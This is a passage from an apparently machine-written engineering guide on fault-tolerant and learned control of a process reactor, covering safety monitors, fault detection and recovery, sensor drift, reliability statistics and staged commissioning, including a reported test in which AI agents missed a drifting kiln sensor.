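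Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of late switching on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path. In 4,000 simulated runs with exactly the dynamics used in the proof, looking ahead by one control step of 0.05 seconds was always enough. On the real robot they injected faults and tried longer look-ahead times, with two backup controllers separately and together on three different curves. The totals are:

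| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The number of faults varied, so the intervention counts are not directly comparable. The violations occurred even though the proof was correct for its model, which left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened when both backups were available. Having two backups gave the learned controller more freedom in simulation, but reduced the safety margin on the real robot. The decision took at most 4.1 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond control period, so computing time was not the problem.

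A monitor can keep the plant safe but intervene so often that the learned controller is no longer useful. If the learned controller runs the reactor for 50 steps between handovers and each recovery takes 22 steps, the plant spends 31% of its time on the backup. Any coolant saved in the other 69% has to make up for that time and the cost of the extra equipment.

In one encouraging set of robot runs on an urban track, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver needed one intervention per run with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The longest intervention lasted 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. However, there were only three runs, and Jäger and colleagues left out interventions at the start and end of the track, which they attribute to breaks in the path data. Before commissioning a plant, engineers should set a maximum share of time on the backup and count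 every intervention towards it, including those with a harmless explanation.

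## Detect faults and recover from them

A backup controller is of little use when the fault is in the cooling valve it shares with the learned controller. The plant then needs another way to cool the tank, and must detect the fault early enough to switch to it. Fault-tolerant control, the branch of control engineering that deals with such problems, follows a standard sequence: detect the fault, isolate the faulty component, estimate how bad the fault is, contain its effects, reconfigure the control system, and return the plant to normal service.

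### Passive and active tolerance

In passive fault tolerance, one fixed controller withstands every fault on a list. The rule u = −1.25x keeps the reactor within 3 degrees even if the valve loses 30% of its strength. The system does not have to detect the fault, so it avoids detection delays and wrong diagnoses. But if the valve loses more than 35% of its strength, no controller can guarantee the 3-degree limit when the reactor is at full feed and already 3 degrees too hot.

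Active fault tolerance means diagnosing the fault and then changing the controller. It can handle larger faults than passive tolerance because it can bring in spare equipment or reduce the load. However, the diagnosis has to come in time, and a wrong one can disrupt a loop that was working. Passive tolerance makes sense for common, moderate faults, and active tolerance for the rest.

### Redundancy, residuals and observers

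All detection depends on redundancy, meaning more than one way to know the same thing. Two thermometers can reveal a disagreement, and with three, software can use the middle reading and ignore the odd one out. A model of the plant can also serve as a second source because it predicts what the next reading should be. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual. For the reactor it is

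r(k+1) = x(k+1) − 1.1·x(k) − 0.5·u(k)

In a healthy plant the residual equals the disturbance w, which is at most 1, so an alarm threshold of 1 gives no false alarms as long as the assumptions hold. If the thermometer is accurate only to 0.1 degrees, the threshold has to rise to 1.21, because the residual uses two readings.

An observer is a model that runs alongside the plant and corrects itself with each reading y:

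x̂(k+1) = 1.1·x̂(k) + 0.5·u(k) + L·(y(k) − x̂(k))

Here x̂ is the estimated deviation, and y − x̂ is the residual. With L = 1.1, the observer gives the same residual as the formula above. With L = 0.6, it keeps half of its previous error at each step. A lasting fault then builds up to twice its one-step effect, while independent random disturbances build up to only about 1.15 times theirs, which makes the fault easier to distinguish from them. A constant disturbance builds up just as much as the fault, so the lower L doesn't help there.

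### How long the reactor has

Suppose the tank is 2 degrees too hot at step 0, the disturbance stays at 1, and the valve suddenly loses 90% of its strength, so b falls to 0.05. The controller keeps applying u = −1.2x, up to the valve's limit of 4 units.

| Step | Deviation (degrees) | Residual | Can the emergency cooler still recover the tank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | not yet available | yes |
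| 1 | 3.08 | 2.08 | yes |
| 2 | 4.20 | 2.66 | yes, if it starts now |
| 3 | 5.42 | 2.80 | no |
| 7 | 11.65 | 2.80 | no, and the tank has passed the shutdown limit of 10 |

The emergency cooler is independent of the valve and removes 1.5 degrees per step. Each step, the reaction adds 10% of the deviation x and the disturbance adds 1 degree, so the tank cools only if 0.1x + 1 < 1.5, or x < 5. The cooler therefore has to start by step 2. The residual crosses the threshold at step 1, which leaves one step to spare.

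At full command, the damaged valve still removes 0.2 degrees per step, which would raise the recovery limit to 7 degrees. An engineer shouldn't rely on this higher limit, because a valve that has just lost nine tenths of its strength may soon lose the rest.

Waiting for a second high residual to confirm the alarm uses up the spare step. So does a cooler that needs one step to start, and with both delays the recovery fails. Acting early also shortens the recovery. With no help from the valve, a cooler started at step 1 brings the tank back below 3 degrees one step later, while one started at step 2 needs ten steps.

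The same fault can stay hidden under the opposite disturbance. With w = −1, the first residual is only 0.08, but the deviation also falls from 2 degrees to 1.08. In this loop, a valve fault does no harm while it stays hidden. Whenever the residual is at most 1, the healthy plant could have reached the new temperature under an allowed disturbance, so a deviation within 2 degrees stays within that limit. When the alarm comes, the deviation is at most 3.08 degrees. All of this assumes that the thermometer is accurate.

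Prompt detection is not always enough, though. If the valve jams in its least-cooling position instead of weakening, the tank reaches 5.2 degrees in the first step, and the valve keeps adding 2 degrees per step, which is more than the cooler removes. Only closing the feed can help in that case. A claim that a plant recovers from actuator faults should therefore list the faults it covers.

### Isolating the fault and estimating its size

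A residual of 2.08 shows that something has changed but not what. At least three causes could produce it, and they differ in what follows:

| Cause | Later residuals | A measurement that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak valve | grow with the size of the command | coolant flow is too low |
| Thermometer suddenly reads 2 degrees high | drop to about −0.2 plus the disturbance | a second thermometer disagrees |
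| Unusually strong disturbance, such as hot feed | stay high whatever the command | feed temperature is high |

The software needs at least one more reading to tell these apart, but that reading arrives at step 2, when the cooler must already be starting. Containment therefore has to come before isolation in this plant, so the containing action should do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. One step of emergency cooling lowers a healthy tank by 1.5 degrees, which is tolerable if the tank is near its setpoint. Leaving the cooler on is not tolerable, because a healthy tank would settle 3 degrees too cold without any disturbance and would keep getting colder with w = −1.

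Estimating the size of a fault is harder than detecting it. In the run above, a command of −2.4 units took the tank from 2 to 3.08 degrees. Since the disturbance is at most 1, b is at most 0.05, so the valve has lost at least 90% of its strength. This bound is tight only because the disturbance was at its maximum. If the disturbance had been 0.5, we could have concluded only that the same fault had cut the valve's strength by at least 48%.

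### Reconfiguring the loop

Engineers distinguish accommodation, which changes only the controller's internal settings, from reconfiguration, which may also change the sensors and actuators it uses. They also have to choose how much to restore, and the minimum is stability. A stricter goal is to reach the same final temperature as before the fault, and the strictest is to follow the same path to that temperature.

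A virtual actuator is a block between the old controller and the damaged plant that adjusts each command so that it has its original effect. If the valve has lost 40% of its strength, the block multiplies commands by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The old controller then works as if the valve were healthy, and its proof still applies as long as the valve can deliver the larger commands. In the reactor, the valve can do this only for deviations of up to 2 degrees.

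That limit matters in the earlier run with a 40% loss. The residual reaches 1.48 at step 1, so the alarm goes off at once, but the tank is already 2.48 degrees too hot. With only a virtual actuator, the tank still crosses the 3-degree limit, but at step 9 instead of step 3. The tank recovers if the software also switches to half feed.

The block also depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the software wrongly estimates that a healthy valve has only a quarter of its strength left, it multiplies every command by four. Each deviation is then followed by one 1.3 times as large in the opposite direction, which makes the loop unstable.

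When a measurement fails, a virtual sensor similarly gives the controller an observer's estimate in its place. In the reactor, the observer still needs another real measurement that depends on the tank's temperature, such as the temperature of the coolant leaving it. Without one, errors in the estimate grow by 10% per step because the plant is unstable, and the disturbance adds to them. If the estimate starts out exact with the tank at the setpoint, a constant disturbance of 1 takes the tank past 3 degrees at step 3 and past 10 at step 8, while the estimate stays at zero.

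### Returning to normal service

Someone has to remove the compensation after a repair, because leaving it in place can be worse than the original fault. Suppose maintenance staff replace the weak valve and clean the cooler, which raises the effect of each command to b = 1, twice its healthy value. With the factor of 1.67 still in place, each deviation becomes −0.9 times itself at the next step. The tank swings between too hot and too cold, the swings shrink by only 10% per step, and a badly timed disturbance can push the temperature past the limit.

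A sensible return procedure checks the repaired component with its own measurement, such as coolant flow, and then removes the compensation as the component comes back into use. The emergency equipment stays ready until the residual has been normal for a set period. The procedure should also include a way to undo a reconfiguration that turns out to be wrong. In ETN's Finnish trade article *Tekoäly ei saa vielä päättää teollisuusverkoissa*, Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania similarly wants AI to present a plan for reversing each change to an industrial network before making it. He knows of no site in Finland where AI changes such a network without human approval.

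### Why slow sensor drift is harder

Thermometer drift corrupts the measurement that the residual relies on. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the reactor's readings obey

y(k+1) = 1.1·y(k) + 0.5·u(k) + w(k) + 0.3

An accurate thermometer would give exactly these readings if a warm afternoon added 0.3 degrees per step. With one thermometer and an unknown disturbance, no program can tell from this loop's records whether the thermometer is wrong or the afternoon is warm. With w at zero, the display settles at 0.6 degrees while the tank is 3.6 degrees too hot. A drift of 0.83 degrees, which uses up the healthy loop's whole margin, adds only 0.083 to the residual.

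A sudden sensor fault is easier to detect than slow drift because the jump appears in the residual for one step. Drift spreads the change over thousands of readings, each of them plausible. Averaging the residual over a long period would reveal a shift of 0.083, but only if the average disturbance is known and constant, and weather makes that unlikely.

A second thermometer largely solves the problem. If each is normally accurate to 0.1 degrees, any disagreement above 0.2 is suspicious. If one drifts by 0.01 degrees per step, the disagreement passes 0.2 after at most 40 steps, while the drift becomes dangerous only after 83. The comparison fails if both drift together, for example when the same deposit coats both probes, so a check based on a different physical principle is better.

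SECOVAC, a kiln company, tells customers whose timber kilns dry less well than they used to that temperature readings shift over time, causing a loss of control. It recommends calibrating the sensors, but not in an electric kettle, because it has found that the heating element damages the electronics.

### A test of AI agents on a drifting sensor

Suppliers are developing AI agents to find problems of this kind. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* describes a collaboration, announced in October 2026, to develop agents that would identify emerging problems in a plant and recommend or initiate corrective actions. Staff would keep control of critical decisions.

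Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested AI agents on a simulated timber kiln. According to the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen, the agents had to monitor the kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. When a moisture sensor gradually drifted, none of the AI models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged and no alarm went off.

The magazine doesn't name the models or say how many runs there were, how fast the sensor drifted, or what other measurements the agents had. The last omission matters most, because the task may have been impossible for anyone if the drifting sensor was the only source of information about moisture. The failure would be much stronger evidence of a weakness in the models if the agents also had, say, the weight of the timber or the energy used for drying. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, seems to have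 had this in mind when he said that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see.

RISE proposes adding descriptions to the data, such as what each sensor measures, where it sits and which values are reasonable. This should prevent some mistakes, because a reading of 50 degrees may be normal in a kiln but a serious fault in a cooling system. It probably won't catch slow drift, because a drifting sensor can stay within its reasonable range for a long time. Comparing the sensor with an independent measurement would help more. In another project, described in RISE's *Measurement of wood moisture content in a continuous timber kiln*, researchers installed a thermal camera on a working kiln to measure the moisture of the stacks. A similar camera could provide the independent measurement.

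The kiln test is part of OTTO, a project on connecting industrial control systems safely to modern IT. *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the project page from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, lists AI close to the process among the work packages and dates the project from April 2026 to April 2029. A useful next test would give the same data to the agents and to a simple comparison between two sensors. If the comparison finds the drift, a plant doesn't need an agent to detect it.

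### Learned recovery from actuator faults

Learned methods are easier to justify for actuator faults, because a simulator can produce as many training examples as needed. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh, 2025) adds a neural network's correction to the output of a model-based controller, without requiring an explicit fault diagnosis. The network was trained with supervised learning, but a reinforcement learning policy could supply the correction instead.

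The design works as follows:

1. Simulate many partial actuator losses and disturbances. The simulator knows each fault, so a program can calculate the ideal correction. After a 50% loss in a single actuator, with no disturbance, the correction equals the original command, and after a 75% loss it is three times the command. A virtual actuator would do the same.
2. Train the network to produce this correction from the tracking error and the original command. The same inputs can occur with different faults, so the trained network can often give only a compromise.
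3. Simulate faults that were not in the training data, and make small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time. Select the layer whose changes lower the average tracking error most.
4. In service, adapt only that layer, using an update rule from a Lyapunov argument with leakage.

The simulated plant was a spacecraft that turns by accelerating four spinning reaction wheels. One wheel lost 50% of its strength from 10 to 25 seconds, and another lost 75% from 20 to 50 seconds. The network had six layers, and the procedure selected the fourth. Adapting that layer gave a smaller tracking error than adapting the first layer, the fifth layer or none. Taheri and colleagues don't report a run that adapted the whole network or only the last layer, which is the usual choice. Their comparison therefore shows that adaptation helped, but not that the new way of choosing a layer is better than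 simply using the last one.

The proof shows that the error shrinks exponentially to within a nonzero bound and stays there, but it does not guarantee that the bound is small enough for a particular specification. It also assumes that every actuator keeps some strength, that the rest of the model is known, and that disturbances act through the same channels as the actuators. It leaves out the wheels' torque limits. This is a serious gap for a process plant, because the valve's limit determined whether the reactor could recover.

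Taheri and colleagues also tried giving the model-based controller an estimate of each fault. Estimating the true 50% loss as 40% improved tracking, but estimating the true 75% loss as 45% made it worse. Their theorem gives a tighter error bound if the estimation error, divided by the estimated remaining strength, is smaller than the true loss. For the second wheel, which had the 75% loss, this ratio is 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55. That is below 0.75, so the condition appears to hold even though tracking got worse. A tighter bound on the error doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so an assessor shouldn't accept a fault estimator just because it meets such a condition.

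The faults outside the training data were new only in their size, timing or combination. They were still partial losses of strength, which is the form the design assumes. The simulations did not cover new kinds of fault, such as a jammed wheel or a drifting gyroscope. The spacecraft also has four wheels for three axes of rotation, so it has a spare actuator that the reactor lacks.

Researchers at KTH in Stockholm have trained an agent to recover from intrusions, rather than component faults, on a system closer to a process plant. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes an emulated network with three supervisory computers, two industrial controllers and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network traffic and can then do nothing, reset one computer or tank process, or reset all the machines in the supervisory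 and control networks.

The best version kept 500 guesses about how far an intruder had got, and performed nearly as well as an agent that could see the whole state of the network. However, it updated its guesses with a model of the attacker's behaviour, which a real plant wouldn't have. The researchers didn't study other networks or kinds of attack, and left operational safety to future work.

That last point would matter a lot in the reactor, because a reset can interrupt control. If the tank is 2 degrees too hot under a constant disturbance of 1, and the valve stays in its normal position during the restart, the tank is more than 10 degrees too hot after six steps. A recovery agent for such a plant must include the plant's deadline in its constraints.

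### How adaptation hides a fault

A controller that adapts to a fault can also hide it. Suppose the reactor's valve wears slowly, and an adaptive program raises the gain so that each deviation still halves at every step. The table compares the program with the fixed rule u = −1.2x under a constant disturbance of 1.

| Valve strength lost | Fixed rule: resting deviation | Adapted gain | Adaptive rule: resting deviation | Largest deviation that full cooling can hold |
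|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 1.71 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40% | runs away | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 45% | runs away | 2.18 | runs away | 1 |

With the fixed rule, the tank gets visibly hotter as the valve wears, which warns the operators. The adaptive rule holds the tank at 2 degrees up to a 40% loss, but the temperature record shows no problem until the valve has no reserve left, and then the temperature runs away. This is dangerous because people usually judge a loop by its temperature record.

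Residuals can hide the fault in the same way. At a 40% loss, with the tank resting at 2 degrees, the residual with the original b of 0.5 is 1.8, which raises an alarm. If the program also updates the detector's model to b = 0.3, the residual is only 1, too small to raise the alarm. The network of Taheri and colleagues learns to cancel the combined effect of faults and disturbances, so its weights don't directly show whether a wheel is weak or an outside force is pushing the spacecraft.

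Sensor drift is even harder for an adaptive controller to detect. If a soft sensor keeps retraining on readings from a drifting instrument, it learns the drift, and its estimates continue to match the instrument's readings even though both are wrong. Laboratory samples can reveal the error, provided the program doesn't discard them as outliers.

The remedy is to keep the detector's model frozen and treat the adapted parameters as measurements. In the reactor, a gain of 1.5 means the valve has lost about 20% of its strength, and an engineer can set a maintenance alarm at that value. Confining the gain to the proved range of 1.24 to 1.33 gives an earlier warning, because the gain reaches the top of that range after a loss of about 10%. If it stays there, the stopping rule for online learning applies.

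## Test, commission and requalify the controller

A controller with a stability proof, a backup and a recovery plan can still fail if its model is wrong, its code contains a mistake, or two faults happen together. The engineer therefore needs evidence of how often the controller fails, and must decide how much of that evidence still applies after a change to the controller or the plant.

### Reliability claims and safety integrity levels

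A reliability claim gives the probability that a system fails within a stated time and under stated conditions. "The controller is 99.9% reliable" leaves out the time and the conditions. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety integrity as the probability of performing the safety functions "under all the stated conditions within a stated period of time" (quoted in Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*).

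The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function needed at most once a year, the level limits the share of demands on which the function may fail. For one needed more often or continuously, the level limits dangerous failures per hour. The table shows the bands listed by the instrument makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, along with the failure-free record that would support each band's upper limit at 95% confidence.

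| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

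These levels apply to safety functions, such as the reactor's shutdown at 10 degrees. The temperature loop normally has no SIL, but the same arithmetic applies to it. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard gives software a reliability target through its SIL, but recommends development methods rather than requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software meets the target. They know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated this adequately.

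### The arithmetic of failure-free operation

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claim of at most one failure in ten million hours therefore requires about 30 million failure-free hours. A hundred identical plants could accumulate these hours in 34 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

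A controller that changes every week runs for only 168 hours per version. Even if no failures occur in that time, the data support only an upper bound of 0.018 failures per hour, or one every 56 hours.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the probability that a system will run for another t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours. For an observer with no prior knowledge, it is t₀/(t₀ + t). After one failure-free week, the probability of a second is 50%, and the probability of a further failure-free year is below 2%.

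Repairing the fault behind each failure and testing again improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 time units after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Between those points, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimate rose less than fourfold. A bad repair can also make a system much worse, as can retraining a network after a failure.

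A plant needs only modest evidence of the controller's reliability when a simpler system can shut the process down if the controller fails. About three failure-free years are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the controller causes at most one shutdown demand a year. If a SIL 2 shutdown function fails on at most 1 in 100 of those demands, the controller will cause at most one accident a century on average, provided no single fault disables both systems. If the controller triggers the shutdown more than once a year, the SIL bands for failures per demand no longer apply.

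### How the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the system, its inputs and its failure rate stay the same, that failures are independent, and that someone notices every failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, add that a changing failure rate would require even more testing.

The assumption about inputs can fail even if the reactor's software doesn't change. Suppose the reactor's valve has lost 40% of its strength, and the disturbance never exceeds 0.7 degrees all year. The tank stays within 2.7 degrees, and the year without failures supports an estimate of at most 0.00034 failures per hour. If a hot afternoon then raises the disturbance to 1 degree, the tank can cross the 3-degree limit on the second step.

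Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the records, so they can't be used to predict what happens when a new plant occasionally produces it. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

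Failures in control systems can also cluster, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes. If the reactor is at risk only in heat waves, a year with ten heat waves provides only ten trials, regardless of how many hours the reactor runs. Even if the controller succeeds in all ten, its failure probability could still be as high as 26% per heat wave. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between tests can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

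Logs can also miss failures. A drifting thermometer, for example, can produce a log that shows none. Logs may also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor whose log counts errors without separating false alarms from missed hazards. They find that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still be too confident.

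### Carrying evidence to a new version or environment

Under IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this understandable but wasteful, because a record from a slightly different system is still relevant. However, it is difficult to judge how relevant such a record is.

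Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, doesn't require a full set of prior probabilities. The engineer states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. Suppose the engineer has confidence θ that the failure rate meets a strict design goal ε, and wants to claim a looser limit p. After n failure-free hours, the lowest confidence in the claim is about

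θ·e^(−εn) / (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn))

If an engineer is already 90% sure from a proof that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, reaching 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁷ takes about 7.5 million failure-free hours instead of 30 million, which is still about 860 years. A single week of failure-free operation raises the confidence from 90% by less than 0.0002 percentage points.

To use a record from an older situation, the engineer also states a confidence φ that the new situation is no worse than the old one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply this to an unchanged autonomous vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume that 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones are adverse, and set φ to 0.9. They test the claim that the vehicle fails at most once per 1,000 scenarios, starting with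 80% confidence that it fails at most once per 10,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises confidence in the claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

More old evidence can eventually reduce confidence. In another vehicle example, Salako and colleagues find that the benefit peaks at roughly 500 million failure-free miles in A. Beyond that, further failure-free miles make it increasingly likely that A is almost perfect, but the stated beliefs still allow B to be much worse. A stronger φ doesn't always reduce the miles required in B either. With 90% confidence in the design goal, a φ of 0.8 made no difference.

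The argument for φ therefore matters a lot. Adding an independent safety monitor to an old controller supports a strong argument, because the new system should fail only where the old one did. Retraining a network supports a much weaker one, because the new version can fail in states that the old one handled. An engineer could cite earlier successful retrainings as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance of another success after n successes as (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge. After eight good retrainings, that chance is 90%. Even after 52 good weekly updates, the expected chance that the next one is bad is 1.9%, which is roughly one bad update a year.

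If the engineer divides the record by operating situation, a change in the environment need not invalidate all of it. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learned components, models the failure probability separately for each situation. For the reactor, these situations might be summer and winter, or a clean and a fouled cooler.

### What simulation can add

A simulator that runs at 10,000 times the plant's speed produces 30 million hours of simulated operation in 125 days. Systems that act rarely are even easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate the time needed to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, assuming each test takes 0.1 seconds. A system with ten inputs a second would need about 1.1 million years, while one with a single input a day would need 1.3 years. They caution that slower systems usually take longer per test, and that someone must also check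 whether each output was right.

Such a result is about the simulator, however. In an aircraft example from Strigini (2025), 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and 10% have one of 10⁻², so a passenger who doesn't know which kind of model they are on faces a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight. Similarly, if there is a 1% chance that the reactor's simulator leaves out a problem that causes a failure every 1,000 hours, the expected failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the target, no matter how long the simulation runs.

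**Searching for violations** works better than random testing when failure requires an unusual sequence of events. Take the reactor with a 30% loss of valve strength, the rule u = −1.2x and one step per second. Thirty million simulated hours with independent disturbances spread evenly between −1 and 1 would probably contain no violation of the 3-degree limit, but a constant disturbance of 1 breaks it on the ninth step. A search program that adjusts the disturbances to reduce the margin in signal temporal logic would move quickly towards that case. If the simulator is wrong, the violation found may not be real, so the engineer should check it in a better model. Missing a real violation is worse, because no search can find one that depends on a valve delay the simulator leaves out.

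**Rare-event sampling** estimates a small probability by making the dangerous conditions common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Each failure counts with the weight

(probability of the conditions in service) / (probability of the conditions in the test)

Suppose the reactor fails only if an extreme hot spell, which occurs on one day in 10,000, coincides with a badly worn valve, which occurs on one day in 1,000. If the two are independent, the reactor fails on one day in ten million. The test makes each occur on half of all simulated days, so a quarter of the days end in failure, and each failure is given a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁷ to correct for this. A thousand simulated days then estimate the probability to within about 11%, while ordinary sampling would need about 3.3 billion days for the same precision. The estimate depends on the assumed probabilities. If heat makes the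 valve stick, so that it is weak in one hot spell out of ten, the real probability is a hundred times higher. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically require validated simulation models or other detailed inputs.

**Fault injection** means causing faults deliberately to check whether the system detects them, contains them and recovers in time. Ten component faults with five sizes each, 20 starting states and four disturbance patterns give 4,000 runs. Testing every pair of different faults takes 90,000. A fault's effect also depends on the disturbance. A weak valve may go unnoticed on a cool day but trigger the reactor's alarm on a hot one, so engineers should inject each fault at the worst moment they can find. The simulated faults may also be too simple. A real valve can stick and then jump, which multiplying every command by 0.6 does not reproduce. Passing all 4,000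 runs shows that the plant withstands the listed faults, but engineers can't estimate a failure rate unless the runs reflect how often each fault occurs.

A **hardware-in-the-loop** test runs the real controller, with its wiring and input cards, against a simulated plant. It can reveal swapped signals, wrong units, missed deadlines and bad restarts that a software-only test does not cover. Because the test runs in real time, three months without a failure can only support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.0014 per hour. Errors in the simulated physics remain, such as the wheel slip missing from the wheeled robot's simulations. Errors in the simulated valve also remain unless the test includes the real one.

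### Comparing learned and conventional controllers

A comparison of two controllers is useful only if they are tested under the same conditions and tuned with similar effort. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, standardised the conditions and tuning effort for four deep RL controllers and a classical baseline. The test problems included flexible mechanical systems, marine and aerial vehicles, and plants whose output first moves the wrong way. The measures included tracking accuracy, settling time, overshoot, actuator use, and robustness to disturbances and model error.

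The learned controllers had advantages in some cases, particularly with nonlinear behaviour, constraints and uncertain conditions, while classical control remained competitive in accuracy, simplicity and reliability on several benchmarks. When the actuators reached their limits and the plant also had dynamics missing from the model, the learned controllers stayed stable and the baseline did not. This is evidence against the assumption that a classical controller is always the safer choice, though it would be stronger if the baseline had been designed for those limits, such as a robust MPC. Agyei and colleagues also ran controllers on a real quadrotor, which remained stable, but none of these plants is a chemical process.

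For process plants, Bloor and colleagues list PC-Gym, a set of simulated control problems that gives researchers a common starting point. They also describe how Petsagkourakis and others trained the RL controller that beat a nonlinear MPC on a batch process. It trained offline on an approximate model, then continued training online to adapt to the true plant. Because the online training changed the controller, a plant adopting this method would have to requalify it after that stage.

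A good average score can hide a failure, which is the result an assessor most needs to see. The reactor gain that was best on average, for example, failed with a worn valve. A benchmark for a hard limit should therefore report the worst run as well as the average. It also needs enough runs, because two controllers with no failures in 100 runs each could both still fail up to 3% of the time.

### Commissioning in stages

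Staged commissioning limits the damage a bad controller can do while evidence accumulates. The table gives illustrative stages for the reactor. In the first two stages, an action u passes if it keeps the next deviation within 3 degrees under the worst disturbance. For the healthy plant, this means |1.1x + 0.5u| ≤ 2.

| Stage | What controls the plant | Move up after | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
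| Replay on records | nothing live; the learned controller sees past data | a year of records with a heat wave and a cooler cleaning, every action passing | any action fails and retraining is needed |
| Running alongside | the fixed rule | 1,000 hours with every action passing and no missed deadline | an action fails or arrives late |
| Advice | the fixed rule; an operator approves setpoint shifts of up to 0.4 degrees | three months in which every approved shift stays within the specification | operators approve shifts without checking them |
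| Limited authority | the fixed rule plus a correction of at most 0.25 units, later 0.5 | 3,000 hours at each limit without exceeding 3 degrees | the limit is broken, or valve loss reaches 15% |
| Full authority | the learned controller behind a safety filter, with a backup | no further stage | the backup runs for over 5% of the time, or a sensor is in doubt |

Replay can't show how the tank's temperature would have changed under the new controller, because the recorded temperatures followed the old controller's actions. Checking one step at a time reduces this problem but can't reveal slow oscillations. Running the new controller alongside the old one has the same weakness, although it does test live sensors and timing. Hours from either stage therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the closed loop is reliable.

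A monitor is similarly hard to judge because its intervention changes what happens next. If the tank stays safe after the monitor switches to the backup, the switch may still have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe using data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The log should therefore contain the software version, inputs and operating mode for every decision. The reconstruction still depends on a model, so it can be wrong.

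The limited-authority stage is the first test of the learned controller in the loop. When the controller's correction is limited to 0.25 units, the reactor still tolerates a valve loss of about 22%, and at 0.5 units it tolerates about 16%. At each limit, running 3,000 hours without a failure takes 125 days and supports a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give this approach a mathematical basis. They keep the risk of early operation acceptable and use safe operation to justify each extension. With no prior knowledge, progress is slow. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the next period has at least a 90% chance of passing without failure only if it is at most a ninth as long as the failure-free operation so far. Going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 this way takes 22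 extensions. A proof or a strong backup lets the engineer start with more confidence and make each extension longer.

Industrial networks may follow a similar path. Timo Lindfors of Advania told ETN that he expects AI to start with tasks where people can contain the consequences, and to get wider limits as those tasks succeed. He also mentions sites where a second expert checks every change beforehand. Requiring the same check before promoting a controller to the next stage would be sensible.

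### What a change invalidates

After a change, the engineer should compare it with the assumptions behind each proof and test. For the reactor, three common changes have quite different effects:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
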